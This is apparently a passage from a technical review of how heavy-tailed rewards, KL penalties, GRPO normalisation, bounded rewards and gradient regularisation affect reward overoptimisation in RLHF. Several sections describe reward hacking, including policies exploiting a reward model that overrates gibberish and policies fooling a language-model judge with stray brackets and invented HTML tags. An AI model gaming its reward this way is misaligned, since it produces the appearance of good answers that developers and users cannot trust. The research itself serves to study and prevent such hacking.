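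The collapse also differs from the one in Theorem 1, where the score grows without bound while the divergence shrinks towards zero. In these runs, the gold score fell as the divergence grew. The runs sampled at most about 48,000 answers, which were very unlikely to include an exploit with a base probability of one in a billion. The results resemble ordinary overoptimisation under a weak penalty more than catastrophic Goodhart.

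As evidence that the stretching worked, Zhang and colleagues report that the moment generating function at t = −0.4 rose from 1.80 to 5.77 million with κ = 8. A negative t gives the most weight to low scores, so this figure describes the lower tail. The slope they report implies that the rewards contributing most to it were near −47.5, which corresponds to unremarkable original scores, only about 1.6 below the reference average.

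A second experiment added zero-mean Weibull noise to the rewards. The gold score again rose and levelled off at orders 2 to 10, but the researchers report no KL run for comparison. The noise did not change any answer's expected reward, so a policy could not exploit it. The experiment therefore tests whether training tolerates noisy rewards, but not whether it avoids overrated answers.

Finally, the gold score comes from another learned model, so it can miss errors that both reward models share, and it can fall when the policy writes good answers that the gold model scores too low.

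### Training on gibberish exploits

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the attack that makes reward models overrate gibberish, to test heavy tails caused by a reward model's faults. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,000 prompts, with eight answers per prompt, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. They passed the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model, which interpreted them using its own, different vocabulary. A separate OpenAssistant reward model served as the gold model and scored the decoded text.

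Under the KL penalty, the Skywork score kept rising while the OpenAssistant score rose and then fell. At orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and then leveled off. The upper tail of the Skywork scores was shorter at these orders, especially at order 4.

This experiment avoids the artificial stretching, but it again uses β = 1 at every order. The gold score is also harder to interpret. A fluent answer in Qwen's vocabulary turns into nonsense when decoded with Llama's, so the OpenAssistant model was scoring nonsense from the beginning, and a higher score might not have meant a better answer. The run is therefore better evidence about the size of extreme rewards than about answer quality.

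### How group normalisation limits outliers

Whichever divergence the developer uses, GRPO's normalisation limits what a single extreme reward can do, and the limit depends on the size of the group. Suppose one of G answers scores Δ and the others score zero. The mean is Δ/G and the standard deviation is Δ·√(G − 1)/G, so Δ cancels from each answer's *advantage*, the normalised reward that training uses:

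advantage of the outlier = √(G − 1)

advantage of each other answer = −1/√(G − 1)

*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no response in a group of G can have an advantage above √(G − 1), and that a response's advantage approaches this maximum if its reward alone grows without limit.

| Rewards normalised together | Outlier's advantage | Each other advantage |
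|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1.7 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 2.6 | −0.38 |
| 200 | 14 | −0.07 |

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers, only the sign of the difference in reward remains. The last row matters for AI agents that take many steps. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes an implementation that pools the rewards for every step of several attempts, up to 200 values, which makes the cap much looser.

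Capping the outlier also shrinks the differences between the other answers' advantages. Suppose seven answers score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The best and worst have advantages that differ by 3. Adding an eighth answer that scores 1,000 shrinks the difference between those same two answers to 0.018. Replacing the mean with a median does not help if the code still divides by the typical deviation from the median, because an outlier inflates that deviation too. The method based on the 2026 proof therefore limits extreme values with a bounded function.

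The cap also doesn't stop training from reinforcing an exploit. If k of the G answers use an exploit with an enormous reward, each of those k gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k), and each of the others gets −√(k/(G − k)). According to the formulas in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), pass/fail rewards would produce the same advantages if using the exploit counted as passing.

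Some newer methods drop the division by the group's standard deviation, for reasons unrelated to outliers. When all the answers to a prompt score about the same, the division magnifies the noise in their scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing it improved both quality and diversity with a Bradley–Terry reward model, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass/fail rewards. A variant called Dr. GRPO also omits the division. Omitting it removes the protection against extreme rewards. An answer that scores 1,000 points above seven equal ones then has an advantage of 875 instead of 2.6.

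*TRiMS* (2026) still divides by a standard deviation but computes it over the whole batch, because dividing by a small group deviation gave too much weight to rare successes. With 64 groups of eight, this would raise the cap on a single outlier from 2.6 to about 20. The outlier would also shrink the differences between answers to every other prompt, because all groups share the same denominator.

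### Bounded rewards

Developers can also limit the reward before the training algorithm uses it. Fu and colleagues recommend passing the score through a sigmoid,

reward = 1/(1 + exp(−(U − U_ref)))

where U_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that an annotator would prefer the new answer to the reference. An answer 5 points ahead receives 0.993, and an answer 50 points ahead receives almost exactly 1.

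They compared this with other transformations by training Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples. The table gives the results after one pass through the data, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The win rates are against the starting model and are corrected for length.

| Reward used in training | Limits | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | none | 0.1% | 2,008 |
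| Standardised score | none | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Score clipped at one standard deviation from the mean | moving | 0% | 3,096 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | upper limit only | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled between minimum and maximum | 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid, average over ten reference answers | 0 and 1 | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The two rewards with fixed limits on both sides did best. Clipping probably failed because it used a running mean and standard deviation, so the ceiling rose with the policy's scores. In a separate comparison, fixed ceilings on the score reduced overoptimisation, much as raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 did.

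Comparing runs at a single checkpoint exaggerates the sigmoid's advantage, because the failed runs have already collapsed by then. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid has little effect on the best win rate during training. Its main benefit is that the win rate stays high for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training. In tests on the HH-RLHF data, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with raw scores but not with the sigmoid, while Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either. The benefit was smaller under GRPO. They attribute this to PPO's *critic*, a second network that predicts rewards and becomes unstable when they are large. GRPO has no critic, and its normalisation may already have limited the largest rewards.

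These experiments did not measure the tails of the scores, so they do not show that heavy tails caused the failures. The longer answers suggest that errors related to length were at least part of the cause.

A policy can still exploit a bounded reward. With the KL coefficient of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, raising the sigmoid reward from 0.5 to 1 offsets the penalty on up to 100 nats of surprise. Exploits gain less as ordinary answers improve, and once those answers receive 0.9, an exploit can add only 0.1, which offsets the penalty on 20 nats.

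Group normalisation can also cancel the effect of bounding a reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* analyses agents that receive a small, bounded bonus for predictions on top of the task reward. If every attempt in a group fails, the bonus may be the main source of differences in their rewards, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges those differences. A bonus that varies by only 0.01 can then affect the update as much as the difference between success and failure does in another group.

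Bounding rewards can also favor the wrong strategy when very large gains or losses are real. In the trading example from Kwa and colleagues, suppose one strategy earns 1 in 99% of cases and loses 200 in the rest, for an average of −1.01, while a safer strategy always earns 0.5. If the designers clip rewards at −10 and 10, the first strategy averages 0.89 and looks better. Clipping is less of a concern when the reward is not the real goal. Researchers training agents on Atari games, for instance, routinely clip changes in the game score to between −1 and 1.

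### Gradient regularisation

The methods so far limit either the reward or the policy's distance from its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead penalises the policy for being where small changes to its parameters would strongly affect the reward. With J as the average reward, the objective is

J − γ·‖∇J‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and ‖∇J‖ is the length of the gradient. The reasoning is that true quality should not change abruptly between similar answers, so a sharp peak in the reward probably reflects an error. The proof assumes a continuous space of answers and a normally distributed policy, neither of which holds for a language model.

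The method calculates a second gradient at slightly altered parameters. In one experiment, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models and tuned the strength of each penalty separately. The AlpacaFarm results are win rates against reference answers, and the GSM8K results are accuracies on school mathematics.

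| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, automatic check, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, automatic check, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, language model as judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
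| GSM8K, language model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty helped on AlpacaFarm even though all the runs used early stopping. This conflicts with the 2022 finding that the penalty has no benefit beyond that of early stopping, and supports the warning that the finding depends on training settings. On GSM8K, where answers were checked automatically, the KL penalty lowered accuracy, probably because it limited how far the policy could optimize a reward that was mostly right.

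The last row shows the worst failure. The judge gave scores from 1 to 5, so the reward could not be heavy-tailed. Without a penalty, the policies trained on this judge learned to fool it with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%.

A policy gradient depends on differences in reward between the policy's own answers, so it vanishes when they all score the same, even if that score is extreme. In the gibberish attack, the trained policy's outputs ended up in a narrow cluster of very high scores. Gradient regularisation might make such a cluster harder to reach, but would do little to move a policy out of it. The researchers acknowledge that their method could favour flat regions where the reward is wrong, although they did not see this happen. They did not test the method on heavy-tailed rewards.

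### Heavy-tailed gradients

Gradients can be heavy-tailed even when rewards are not. This concern predates the work on reward tails in RLHF, and Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study of heavy-tailed gradient noise in large-scale optimisation. In reinforcement learning, one source of heavy tails is the ratio between an answer's probability under the current policy and its probability under the slightly older policy that wrote it. If each of 500 tokens changes the log of this ratio by an independent random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the total change has a standard deviation of about 2.2. The ratio is then roughly log-normal, and it is about 800 when its log is three standard deviations above the mean.

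PPO and GRPO clip the probability ratios between the new and old policies, and many training programs also cap the gradient's norm. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* treats extreme rewards and bursts in these ratios as separate problems that need separate corrections. Because bursts in the ratios can also produce heavy-tailed gradients, a heavy-tailed gradient doesn't show that the reward is heavy-tailed.

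### How widely training still uses a KL penalty

Whether developers use a KL penalty now depends partly on the source of the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that recent work with automatically checked rewards has generally dropped the penalty, and cites the 2025 recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples. Developers drop it because it slows training and may not improve results, though the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. A penalty remains common when the reward comes from a learned reward model or a language model acting as a judge, and leaving it out is riskier in those cases. This account covers a few openly documented models, so it does not show what the largest companies do.

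Some developers keep the penalty but periodically reset the reference to the current policy. In theory, the best policy after i rounds is the same as after one round with a penalty of β/i, so each reset weakens the restraint. Even so, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on a summarisation task from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β matched this. The researchers attribute the improvement to training reaching flatter regions of the reward between resets.

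Where developers have dropped the KL penalty, theorems about its failure no longer apply to the training objective. Clipped updates, the learning rate and the length of the run then limit how far the policy moves, but none of these limits is based on a comparison with the base model.
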